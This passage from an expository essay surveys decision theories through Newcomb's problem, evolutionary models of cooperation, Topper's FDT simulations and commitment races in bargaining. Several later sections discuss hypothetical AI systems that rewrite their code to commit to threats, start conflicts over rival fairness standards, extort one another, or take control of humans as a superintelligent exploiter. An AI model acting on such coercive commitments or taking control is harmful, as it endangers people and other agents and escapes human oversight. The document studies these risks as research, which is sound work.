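An answer to Newcomb's problem also doesn't show which procedure a person uses. Few of Schwarz's one-boxing students, for example, were following EDT. As the writer Brian Tomasik noted about polls on the problem, some people may be unsure which theory is right and choose the option that would cost them less if they were wrong. If someone weights the $979,000 evidential advantage of one-boxing and the $1,000 causal advantage of two-boxing by her confidence in each theory, she should take one box as long as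 she gives evidential reasoning at least a 1 in 980 chance of being right. Tomasik suggested reducing the large prize to $1,001, and the tester who questioned the seven language models took the idea from him.

### Choosing a procedure before the prediction

The closest thing to a switch in this evidence is an anecdote. A member of an online forum changed Newcomb's problem so that the player writes a program to choose for her, and the predictor reads the program before filling the boxes. When the member asked a few people who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem, they said they would write a program that takes only one box.

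Their answer is what CDT recommends, and it suggests that at least some two-boxers distinguish between acting after the prediction and choosing a procedure before it. But the member asked only a few people, and no money was at stake. Writing a program for one game is also closer to binding oneself than to switching decision procedures.

None of these studies tests whether an agent that understands its own decision procedure would replace it after reflection. A direct test would let participants choose a procedure, some before the predictor examines them and others afterwards. Causal agents should agree to one-box only if they choose before the examination, while evidential agents that haven't seen inside the boxes should agree either way. Charging participants to switch would show how much they value switching, and including decisions other than Newcomb's problem would show whether they want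 a new procedure or only a commitment to one-box in that problem.

Language models would be convenient subjects because an experimenter could train two versions of a model, as the researchers did with Kimi, and let the original choose which one will play. The original would have to choose before a predictor tests the version that will play, or before the experimenter copies that version. The problems would also need to be unfamiliar, since a model trained on thousands of discussions of Newcomb's problem might pick the one-boxing version without working out what it would gain from that choice.

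## Which procedures spread in a population

A decision procedure can become more common without any agent choosing it. If the agents that use it do better than the rest, they may spread it by having more offspring or imitators. Evolutionary game theory models this with a population whose members each play in a fixed way, meet other members, and leave more successors like themselves the higher their payoffs are. Causal agents ignore correlations that evidential and FDT agents take into account, and these models can show when this shrinks causal agents' share of the population.

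### Recognising who will cooperate

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two dispositions. A "straightforward maximizer" does whatever is best for it given what it expects others to do, so it defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. A "constrained maximizer", like the farmer who returns his neighbour's help, cooperates with others of its kind. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden describes the constrained maximizer as a player who works out what the players would have agreed to if they could make binding contracts, and does its part if it is assured that the others will do theirs.

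People need some basis for that assurance. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) recounts that an early version of Gauthier's argument assumed everyone could see everyone else's disposition. After Parfit pointed this out, Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with reasonable accuracy but not certainty.

Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for being the cooperator, *u″* if both cooperate and *u′* if both defect, with *u″* larger than *u′*. Players meet at random, and a share *r* of them are constrained maximizers. When two of these meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, it takes the other for one of its own kind with probability *q* and loses out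 by cooperating. The average payoffs are

Constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

Straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Constrained maximizers do better if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*))

The first term on the right compares what a player gains by exploiting someone with what it gains by cooperating. The second comes from the constrained maximizers' losses to the others, and it grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. If *u′* is 1/3 and *u″* is 2/3, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/*r*. The table uses these values, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, so *p*/*q* is 4.

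| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained maximizer's payoff | Straightforward maximizer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.300 | 0.347 |
| one third | 4 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.567 | 0.453 |

Constrained maximizers spread until they take over if they start as more than one third of the population, and die out if they start below that. When only a tenth of the others are constrained maximizers, for example, a constrained maximizer meets partners it can cooperate with too rarely to make up for the times it is fooled, so it would do better as a straightforward maximizer. Which disposition prevails therefore depends on how common each was at the start and how well people can read one another.

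*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds accidental exploitation to the model. This can happen when one constrained maximizer recognises another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognise it and defects. Such exploitation doesn't have to hurt constrained maximizers as a group. In the example, the two players get 0 and 1, an average of 1/2, while mutual defection would have given them 1/3 each. If players judge each other independently, the condition keeps its form, and *p* becomes the chance that one constrained maximizer recognises another, whether or not the recognition is mutual.

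### When like meets like

Gauthier's players meet at random, but relatives often live close together, and people can choose whom they deal with. Skyrms argues in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that the right framework for populations where meetings are not random is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT.

If pairing is random, every strategy meets the same mix of partners, so its average payoff depends on how common each strategy is in the whole population. If pairing is not random, the average has to use the partners that players of that strategy actually meet:

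Average payoff of *B* = Σ P(partner plays *A* | player plays *B*) × payoff of *B* against *A*

This formula has the same form as the evidential score for an act, with the partner's strategy as the state of the world. When pairing is random, the probabilities don't depend on *B*, and the formula looks like the causal score instead.

The payoffs from the dilemma against a copy (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 and 0 if only one defects) show how much difference this makes. Let *x* be the share of cooperators, and let the assortment *a* be the difference between a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector's chance of meeting one. Sobkowicz, in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, likewise defines assortment by how the frequencies of such meetings differ. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*x*, and a defector meets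 one with probability (1 − *a*)*x*. Their average payoffs are

Cooperators: 2*a* + 2(1 − *a*)*x*

Defectors: 1 + 2(1 − *a*)*x*

Cooperators average 2*a* − 1 more than defectors, whatever their share of the population, so that share grows whenever *a* is above 1/2. If *a* is 0.6 and only 1% of the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.208 and defectors 1.008.

An evidential agent makes the same calculation about its own choice. It cooperates if cooperating rather than defecting would raise the probability that its partner cooperates by more than 1/2. This matches the 75% threshold in the dilemma against a copy, because a 75% chance of a matching move means the copy would cooperate with probability 0.75 if the agent cooperated and 0.25 if it defected. So selection in a sorted population favors acts by the same standard EDT uses, and an act that CDT always rejects can spread to the whole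 population.

But a cooperator can still gain by defecting. Suppose cooperators meet one another because offspring settle near their parents. One who starts defecting still has cooperative neighbours, and gets 3 instead of 2. Her descendants will defect too, and as they fill the neighbourhood, they will mostly meet one another and get 1. A causal agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to count this later loss. It would have a reason to cooperate if defecting changed whom it met, for instance because partners could leave.

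Critics of Skyrms's work have shown that some of his results depend strongly on correlated meetings, and have questioned whether the correlations exist in the form he needs. With these payoffs, cooperators who can't tell anyone apart need a high assortment, above 1/2. Much less is enough if players can also recognise one another. When constrained maximizers are very rare and have an assortment of *a*, they meet one another in a share *a* of their encounters. In Gauthier's example, their share of the population then grows if *p*/*q* exceeds (1 − *a*)/*a*. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, an assortment just above 0.2 is enough. Family groups or small towns could thus allow constrained maximizers to start spreading when random meetings would not.

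The cooperators' advantage of 2*a* − 1 rises linearly with assortment because each type always plays the same way. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) studies agents that have a model of how their world works and estimate its details from what they see. If both types have fixed preferences, a type that can resist an invader both when pairing is random and when each type meets only its own can also resist it at every level of assortment in between. This can fail for agents that learn, even if the established type has a correct model of the world. The invaders learn from their encounters, so a change in whom they meet also changes what they believe and how they play. A mistaken model might therefore gain a foothold at an intermediate level of assortment when it would fail at either extreme.

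### A simulated contest between FDT and CDT

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has named decision theories compete in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 7 each and mutual defection pays 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. These are Gauthier's payoffs on a different scale. The population consists of "Defectors", who represent causal agents; "Cooperators", who cooperate with everyone; and FDT agents.

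Before each game, a player receives a signal of the other's type. It is right 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% is split between the two wrong types. Defectors and Cooperators ignore the signal. An FDT agent works out whether cooperating with apparent FDT agents is worthwhile, given that other FDT agents will make the same decision when they receive the same signal. With equal numbers of each type, it decides to cooperate with apparent FDT agents and defect against everyone else. The average payoffs in the first generation are then 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators.

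Topper simulated 10,000 agents, who each played 100 games per generation. After each generation, he copied 1% of them and removed 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. He also gave 0.1% a new type at random. The FDT agents took over. When he varied the accuracy of the signal, they needed it to be right about 65% of the time to take over. At 60% or below, they always defected and spread only as fast as the Defectors.

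This threshold depends on how FDT agents calculate whether to cooperate. Once the Cooperators have died out, cooperation is worthwhile at 65% accuracy only if FDT agents are more than about 47% of the population, and at 60% accuracy only if they are more than about 62%. While FDT agents defect against everyone, neither they nor the Defectors have an advantage, so their shares stay near one half, which is enough for FDT agents to start cooperating at 65% accuracy but not at 60%.

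In another run, Topper started with nine Defectors for every FDT agent. Without mutation, the ratio stayed about the same. With mutation, which randomly changed agents' types, the number of FDT agents slowly grew. They began cooperating when the two groups were about equal in size, and then took over. A rare FDT agent is safer than a rare constrained maximizer because it defects until there are enough others like it. But defecting also gives it no advantage over Defectors while it is rare, so FDT agents depend on chance or mutation to become common.

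Topper's conclusion that FDT agents can never do worse than causal agents in this game doesn't follow from the fact that they cooperate only when it raises their own expected payoff. A type spreads only if it does better than its rivals, and an FDT agent that mistakes a Defector for another FDT agent gives the Defector a payoff of 10. Suppose the signal has only two values, "FDT" and "Defector", and is right 65% of the time. In a population that is 80% FDT agents, an FDT agent that sees the "FDT" signal expects about 4.4 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Over all their games, FDT agents then average 5.35 and Defectors average 5.68, so the Defectors spread. The ratio of correct to mistaken recognition is 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.9, which is below the 2 that Gauthier's condition requires even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer. Defectors don't spread this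 way in Topper's simulation because half of a Defector's misleading signals identify it as a Cooperator, and FDT agents defect against Cooperators too, which halves the Defectors' chances to exploit them.

Topper also tested the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, using prizes of 1,000 and 10,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the first one behind on seeing both full. The average payoffs are

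One box: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910

Both boxes: 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

FDT agents took over quickly, even when the population began with none and the first ones arose by mutation. Being rare didn't hold them back, because each agent deals with the predictor and doesn't need to find others like itself. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too close in value, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so neither type has an advantage.

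### Fakes and the cost of checking

Topper's agents can't fake their signals, and reading them carries no penalty. He defends the assumption that people are partly transparent by pointing to poker, where players study one another's faces as well as the cards. He also cites the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis that human intelligence developed largely because people needed to detect and conceal lies. If the hypothesis is right, it also gives a reason to doubt that signals would stay reliable, since defectors who hid their type well would leave more descendants.

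In Gauthier's model, a straightforward maximizer that passes for a constrained one raises *q*. With the example's payoffs, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones only if *q* is below a third of *p* when they make up half the population, and below half of *p* even when they make up nearly all of it. If constrained maximizers mistook mimics for their own kind as often as they recognised each other, *p*/*q* would be 1 and they would do worse whatever their share of the population. Gauthier expected people to get better at detecting dispositions, and so to cooperate more often. As Uzan-Milofsky presents his argument, this raises *p* and leaves *q* unchanged. But practice in detection doesn't help much if others are practising concealment, and Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says little about whether people can detect dispositions or how that skill would develop.

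Checking other people also takes time and effort. Suppose every check reduces a constrained maximizer's payoff by *d*. With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2 and equal numbers of each type, its advantage in the table is only 0.033, so constrained maximizers become a smaller share of the population if *d* is larger than that. If nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, the advantage is about 0.13, so they can still do better with a larger *d*.

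Once straightforward maximizers are rare, checking for them can lower a player's average payoff. A player that trusts everyone gets 0 from every straightforward maximizer it meets. A player that checks avoids this four times in five and gets 1/3 instead, so checking adds an average of about 0.27 for each straightforward maximizer it meets. If each check reduces a player's payoff by 0.01 and fewer than about 4% of the population are straightforward maximizers, players that trust everyone do better. They then become more common, which makes exploitation advantageous again. A cooperative population could therefore alternate between checking and trusting, or settle on a mixture that always includes some exploiters.

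Uzan-Milofsky raises a further cost, that of keeping known exploiters out. When two people meet, a constrained maximizer can simply defect against an exploiter. But an athlete who has agreed not to take steroids and suspects one competitor of taking them can't take them against only that competitor. Likewise, someone who pays for a road or a lighthouse has no cheap way to stop a tax evader from using it. Gauthier wanted people to cooperate without the powerful sovereign that Thomas Hobbes thought necessary to enforce agreements. In Uzan-Milofsky's view, Gauthier would not have achieved much if a costly system for excluding cheats took the sovereign's place. Models in which players meet in pairs, such as Topper's, leave this cost out.

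### The same behaviour from different reasoning

The agents that took over in Topper's simulations spread because of how they acted, so a program that knew nothing of decision theory but followed a list of rules for when to cooperate would have spread just as fast. Topper left out evidential agents, partly because EDT is unpopular among decision theorists. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, an evidential agent could have treated its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents would cooperate, and might well have matched FDT's results. The two would have acted differently in the transparent boxes problem, since an evidential agent that sees both prizes takes them.

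It can be hard to tell from an outcome which decision procedure the players used, as shown by a game that the philosopher David Hodgson discussed and Sugden retells as a football problem. One player has to pass to a teammate, and each must choose left or right without consulting the other. They have an 11% chance of scoring if both go right, a 10% chance if both go left, and no chance if they split up. Right seems the obvious choice for both, but Sugden argues that a player who asks only what he should do, given what he expects of his teammate, has no decisive reason to choose it. Going right is best only if his teammate does too, and the teammate has the same problem. Players who ask "What should we do?" can settle on right directly. Sugden thinks constrained maximizers reason in much this way.

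Selection does not distinguish between these ways of thinking. If a share *x* of the players go right, and teammates are paired at random, going right gives an 11*x*% chance of scoring and going left a 10(1 − *x*)% chance. Going right spreads only if *x* is above 10/21, or about 48%. A population that starts below that share will end up with everyone going left, including any who could have reasoned their way to the better answer. If everyone goes right, some may be thinking as a team, some may expect others to go right because they always have, and some may go right out of habit.

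*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) finds a similar agreement in a game where authors submit strategies that are visible to one another. These authors want to maximise everyone's total welfare, and the paper analyses their choice in two ways. In the first, each author picks the best response to the strategies the others are submitting. In the second, authors reason as FDT recommends and ask what all authors like them should submit, since the same goals and evidence will lead them to the same conclusion. Both analyses recommend making altruism conditional, so someone who saw only the submitted strategies could not tell which kind of author had written them.

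### Whether an individual would switch

Gauthier, unlike Topper, wanted to show that a rational person would choose to become a constrained maximizer, and then that it is rational to act as one. Franssen argues that the model doesn't establish even the first step in general. It fits a single person entering a population whose other members follow fixed rules, because the newcomer can take the share of people following each rule as given. When two rational people meet, each must choose a disposition while the other is choosing too. Franssen finds that both will then become constrained maximizers only under very demanding assumptions.

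A causal agent that could choose its disposition, and whose choice others could detect, would make the same comparison as in the table. It would not become a constrained maximizer in a population with few of them. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, all the members get 1/3 if nobody switches, and would get 0.6 if everybody did. But a causal agent can't count on others to switch because it does, so it has to wait until a third of the population has switched. An evidential agent might switch sooner if it regarded its own switch as good evidence that many others like it were switching at the same time.

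## Which procedures win when agents bargain and commit

A causal agent deciding whether to become a constrained maximizer does best to wait until enough others have switched. In bargaining, though, waiting can put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that has irrevocably committed to a hard demand may get what it wants from one that can still give way, so each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done.

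### The race to commit

Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. He argues that consequentialist agents, which he defines narrowly as agents that disregard how their options came about, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to credible threats, because once a threat has been made, giving in is the best option left. Concern for reputation often restrains them. A consequentialist child won't hand over her lunch money if she expects this to invite more bullying, but she will if the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little.

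The standard example is Chicken, here with payoffs that treat the drivers alike. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver can commit by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. Suppose that a driver who waits will look at what the other has done and swerve if he has committed, and that two drivers who both wait will both swerve. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver has already committed. The expected payoffs are

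Commit without looking: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*

Wait and look: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−1) = −*p*

Committing is better than waiting if *p* is below 1/10. If both drivers put *p* at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and each gets −10.

Drivers with accurate beliefs do much better. If each commits with probability 1/10, committing and not committing are equally good for both drivers, so neither gains by changing. They crash in 1% of games and get −0.1 each on average, while two drivers who couldn't commit would get 0. The worst outcomes therefore come from agents that misjudge one another, and agents that commit early have had little time to learn about their rivals.

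Which agent counts as committing first in this race depends on what each agent knows, and only indirectly on when each commits. If one driver commits on Monday and the other commits on Tuesday without hearing about it, neither yields. But if the first driver works out on Sunday that the second will commit on Tuesday whatever happens, the first yields. Thinking carefully about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo says that consequentialist agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but that each benefits individually from committing sooner.

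An agent's decision procedure affects whether it joins the race. A causal agent holds *p* fixed, as in the calculation above. An evidential agent that expects a similar rival to make the same choice 90% of the time values committing at 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9 and waiting at −0.1. It therefore waits, even if it previously thought the rival would probably not commit. This doesn't help it against a rival that reasons differently.

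Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, because the agent settles how it will respond to every rival it might meet. Based on its prior beliefs, it will threaten rivals that seem likely to yield and yield to rivals that seem to have already committed, so poor prior beliefs lead to poor commitments. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself. He also describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She might have been seriously harmed if she had been able to commit to it.

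People rarely carry out threats when doing so would hurt them, but Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems may differ, because an AI system could commit itself by altering its code, others could more easily verify the commitment, and some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

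A commenter on his post objected that a commitment has no effect on a rival that doesn't know about it. If a driver wears a blindfold, her opponent gains nothing by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. But she still has to decide whether to swerve. If she drives on, she has in effect committed herself too, and she will crash into anyone who did the same.

### Incompatible ideas of fairness

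Agents that only want to protect themselves can still end up in conflict. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

Both solutions are reasonable ways to share the gains from a deal. The Nash solution picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. To see how they can differ, suppose two agents must divide 10 units of energy and get nothing if they don't agree. The first agent values every unit equally, and the second can use only 5 units.

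| Solution | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6⅔ | 3⅓ |

The Nash solution gives each agent 5 units, which maximises the product of their payoffs at 25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of its maximum payoff. The maximum is 10 for the first agent and 5 for the second, so they get 6⅔ and 3⅓. If each agent has committed to insisting on the solution that favours it, the first claims 6⅔ units and the second claims 5. These claims add up to 11⅔, more than the 10 units available, so both agents get nothing, and each would regard the other as the aggressor.

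The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler case in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

Each could instead commit to demanding 60% *unless* the other has made an incompatible commitment. The agenda explains that an AI system may still prefer the unconditional commitment, because it may fear that others will make high demands if they can see it will back down. An agent that makes its commitment conditional must also decide which conditions to include. While considering exceptions, it may realise that some rival will threaten it regardless, and add an exception for that rival.

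### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races only occur between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. He argues from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. A narrow consequentialist accepts any positive amount. Yudkowsky would accept a split he considers fair, here $5 each, but if the other player demanded $6, he would accept with a probability just under 5/6. The other player would then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so they gain nothing by demanding more than a fair share.

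The same rule applies to any demand above $5. The table shows the results at the limit, and in practice the player would accept slightly less often.

| Demand | Chance of accepting | Demanding player expects | Responding player expects | Responding player gets by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $4.00 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
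| $9 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $1.00 |

One advantage of the rule is that small disagreements about fairness do little damage. If the other player honestly believes that $5.50 is fair, the two players will still reach a deal about 91% of the time.

The idea also works in Chicken. A driver facing a rival who has committed to driving on could swerve with probability just under 10/11. The rival then expects slightly less than the 0 he would have got if both had waited, so he had no reason to commit. But if he has already committed, the driver expects about −1.82, when she could have had −1 by always swerving.

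A narrow consequentialist won't follow such a rule once someone has made an unfair demand, since $4 for certain is better than an expected $3.33. But it may have good reason to install the rule beforehand. Suppose the rival has either already committed to demanding $6 or will inspect the agent's procedure first. An inspecting rival will demand $9.99 from an agent that accepts everything and $5 from one that follows the rule. The rule therefore gains the agent $4.99 if the rival inspects and costs it about $0.67 if the rival has already committed. It is worth installing unless the chance that the rival has already committed is above about 88%.

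Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases well. He has since argued that agents tend to move away from narrow consequentialism, because an agent that understands commitment races has a reason to become harder to bully. He adds that agents seldom start out as narrow consequentialists, because evolution, culture or training gives them defences against exploitation. For example, people's readiness to take revenge on someone who murders their family is in some ways an inborn commitment. If enough agents have such defences, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights, and others may join forces against the bully.

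The larger an unfair demand is, the more rivals must refuse it to make it unprofitable. If some rivals refuse every unfair demand and the rest accept, demanding $9 is better than demanding $5 unless at least 4/9 of rivals refuse. For a demand of $6, 1/6 is enough. Yudkowsky's rule deters less in a mixed population, because a player who follows it refuses only often enough to remove the gain from making unfair demands of that player. If half of all rivals accept anything and the other half follow the rule, someone who can't tell them apart expects about $5.50 from demanding $6. To make that demand unprofitable, the other half would have to accept it less than two thirds of the time.

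Kokotajlo still worries about the AI systems people will actually build. Developers might deliberately make them narrow consequentialists, since experts asked about rationality tend to recommend CDT, EDT or standard game theory. A system might also absorb such ideas early and end up in a commitment race before it is capable enough to replace them.

### Rivals that have already committed

Critics of Yudkowsky's reply point out that bullies can use the same reasoning. An agent that thinks compromising would weaken its bargaining position may commit to an unfair demand and to ignoring whatever its rivals do in response. When it commits, it may have good reason to think most rivals will yield. If more than 5/9 of them accept a demand for $9, the policy pays on average, even though the agent gets nothing when it meets a rival who always refuses.

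Kokotajlo answers that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, because nobody profits from threatening it. It can still suffer if it meets agents that are already committed to carrying out their threats. Whether it should make itself unexploitable depends partly on how many such agents it expects to meet. He thinks they will be rare, but not that this removes the problem.

Another critic imagined a rival that punishes agents for their standard of fairness. If the rival thinks $7 is its fair share, it could punish every agent whose standard is $5, and punish more harshly the further the standard is from its own. Adopting the rival's standard would then be the best response, just as accepting $5 is meant to be the rival's best response to Yudkowsky's rule. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't let anyone gain by being one step more sophisticated, and would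 refuse. The critic accepted that they *could* do this but saw no reason to expect most of them to. An agent that initially believed others were simulating it and would give in might rationally be stubborn instead.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in principle. He said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Dai found it plausible that every agent would simply try to win the race by being as clever as possible, or that races would be mixed with trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't solve a basic structural problem, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should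 have.

The Ultimatum Game makes the problem look easier than it is, because an even split of $10 is an obvious standard. When two agents value different things and have different alternatives to a deal, as in the energy example, several standards may be plausible. Yudkowsky's rule specifies how an agent should respond to a demand that exceeds its own standard, but it doesn't give agents a shared standard.

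Dai and Kokotajlo also disagree about how bad the results would be. Kokotajlo finds some reassurance in human society, where most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. Dai thinks exploitation by superintelligent systems could be much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent rebellions, while a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI system that serves it and hand over control.

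### Making commitments safer

Agents that couldn't make commitments would avoid these races, but they would also lose many opportunities to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes credible commitments as dual-use. For example, an AI system could make itself more trustworthy by committing to erase any private information others reveal to it, but the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship. Most proposals therefore try to make commitments less dangerous.

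One approach is to punish excessive demands in proportion. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) have plenty of time to think before they commit, as long as they avoid looking at each other's commitments first. Each can then choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other's. In its example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *s* is the share each ends up with,

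*s* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *s*)

which gives 47%. A small overlap therefore costs them 6% of the pie, and not all of it.

The second part of the punishment is meant to deter gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in case the other asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if it was wrong. But the punishment becomes severe as demands grow. If each agent demands *d* percent and punishes the other in the same way, each is left with 200 − 3*d* percent. If both demand 60%, each gets only 20%, so the scheme helps much less when agents misjudge one another badly.

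Within days, the post's author found what may be a fatal flaw in the scheme. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rival that had committed before realising the exception existed. The agent would expect this exception only to help, because it avoids a fight without encouraging extreme demands from anyone who knows about it. But if many agents reason this way, those who make extreme demands in ignorance will win, and the race to commit starts again. The author now thinks the scheme might still limit the damage from small overlaps.

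Another proposal adds a waiting period. Agents would register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network, and the commitments would become binding only after a fixed time. Before then, each agent would submit a sealed decision on whether to withdraw. An agent that registered later could make its decision depend on that of an agent that registered earlier, but not the reverse. For example, when two drivers have both committed to driving on, the one that registered later could withdraw if the other did not, and they would avoid a crash. The waiting period would also give them time to notice that their commitments conflict. The main difficulty is that an agent could commit itself in some other way, so the scheme only works if outside commitments are hard to make or hard to believe.

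The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. For instance, they might agree to simulate a war if bargaining fails and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. Or an agent might give its successor a "surrogate goal", so that it also cares about preventing something harmless. Others could then threaten to do the harmless thing, and little would be lost if they carried out the threat.

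These changes could easily backfire if agents became more aggressive because fighting had become less harmful. In Chicken, suppose the drivers agree to replace a real crash with a simulated one in which each loses 2. Committing without looking is then better than waiting as long as *p* is below 1/2. If both drivers adjust to this, each commits half the time and loses 0.5 on average, five times as much as when crashes were deadly. If they instead keep committing only a tenth of the time, their average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The proposal therefore requires agents to bargain as though conflict were still as harmful as before.

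The agenda's example concerns two agents negotiating over the values of a superintelligence they will build. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. In the safer version, both keep their demands, but if talks fail and both have agreed to this in advance, they try to take control without the doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) identified conditions under which each agent would want to join an arrangement like this and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. Agents must be able to verify what the others would have demanded without the arrangement, and must expect that those who stay out won't bargain harder against those who join.

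The organisation expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out first. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed all the humans, the system could then never adopt a surrogate goal. According to the agenda, current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with a lot of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that outside participants at a February workshop stressed the need for more conceptual work and for testing whether models make clear mistakes.

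### One cent for the causal agent's successor

Some decision procedures may make agents much easier to exploit in bargaining than others. In a 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that an agent using logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, could take nearly everything from a causal agent. In an Ultimatum Game over $10, the logical agent would refuse any share below $9.99. A causal agent that knew this would offer $9.99 and keep one cent, because any lower offer would leave it with nothing.

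Yudkowsky thinks that Son-of-CDT would do no better. The causal agent expects that, whatever successor it builds, the other agent will refuse less than $9.99, so it builds one that will accept a cent. The other agent holds out for $9.99 because it has already predicted this reasoning. The causal agent believes its choice of successor can't affect that demand, for the same reason that it pays the researcher in Retro Blackmail.

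Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, gave an aligned superintelligence using CDT a more than 99% chance of saving humanity. He asked why such a system, if it were the first of its kind, couldn't make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky answered that the CDT agent would predict that the rival would ignore the attempt.

We can extend the example to work out how confident the causal agent must be in this prediction to settle for a cent. Let *r* be its probability that the rival will look at the successor and accept $5 if it finds that the successor never offers more. A stubborn successor then expects $5 × *r*, while one that gives in gets one cent, so being stubborn is better if *r* is above 1 in 500. A causal agent with even slight doubts about its prediction therefore won't settle for a cent. A rival that wanted it to give in would have to leave it more, at least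 $0.50 if *r* were 10%. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds, since the rival could then take $9.50.

Cohen also questioned which agents the rival would treat as a causal agent's offspring. If it exploited every agent created after some causal agent had existed, it would have to exploit nearly everyone, because some humans have presumably reasoned causally. It might offer one cent to an agent of its own kind whose human designer had a causal ancestor. But if it treated any kind of new agent fairly, a causal agent would build that kind. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that all causal agents would tend to build, and that it is as easy to exploit as CDT.

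Cohen's argument is strong when a rival judges agents only by the program they run, because the causal agent can choose its program. The argument is weaker when the rival considers why an agent runs its program, because the rival could then treat two identical programs differently if a causal agent had installed one of them to get a better deal.

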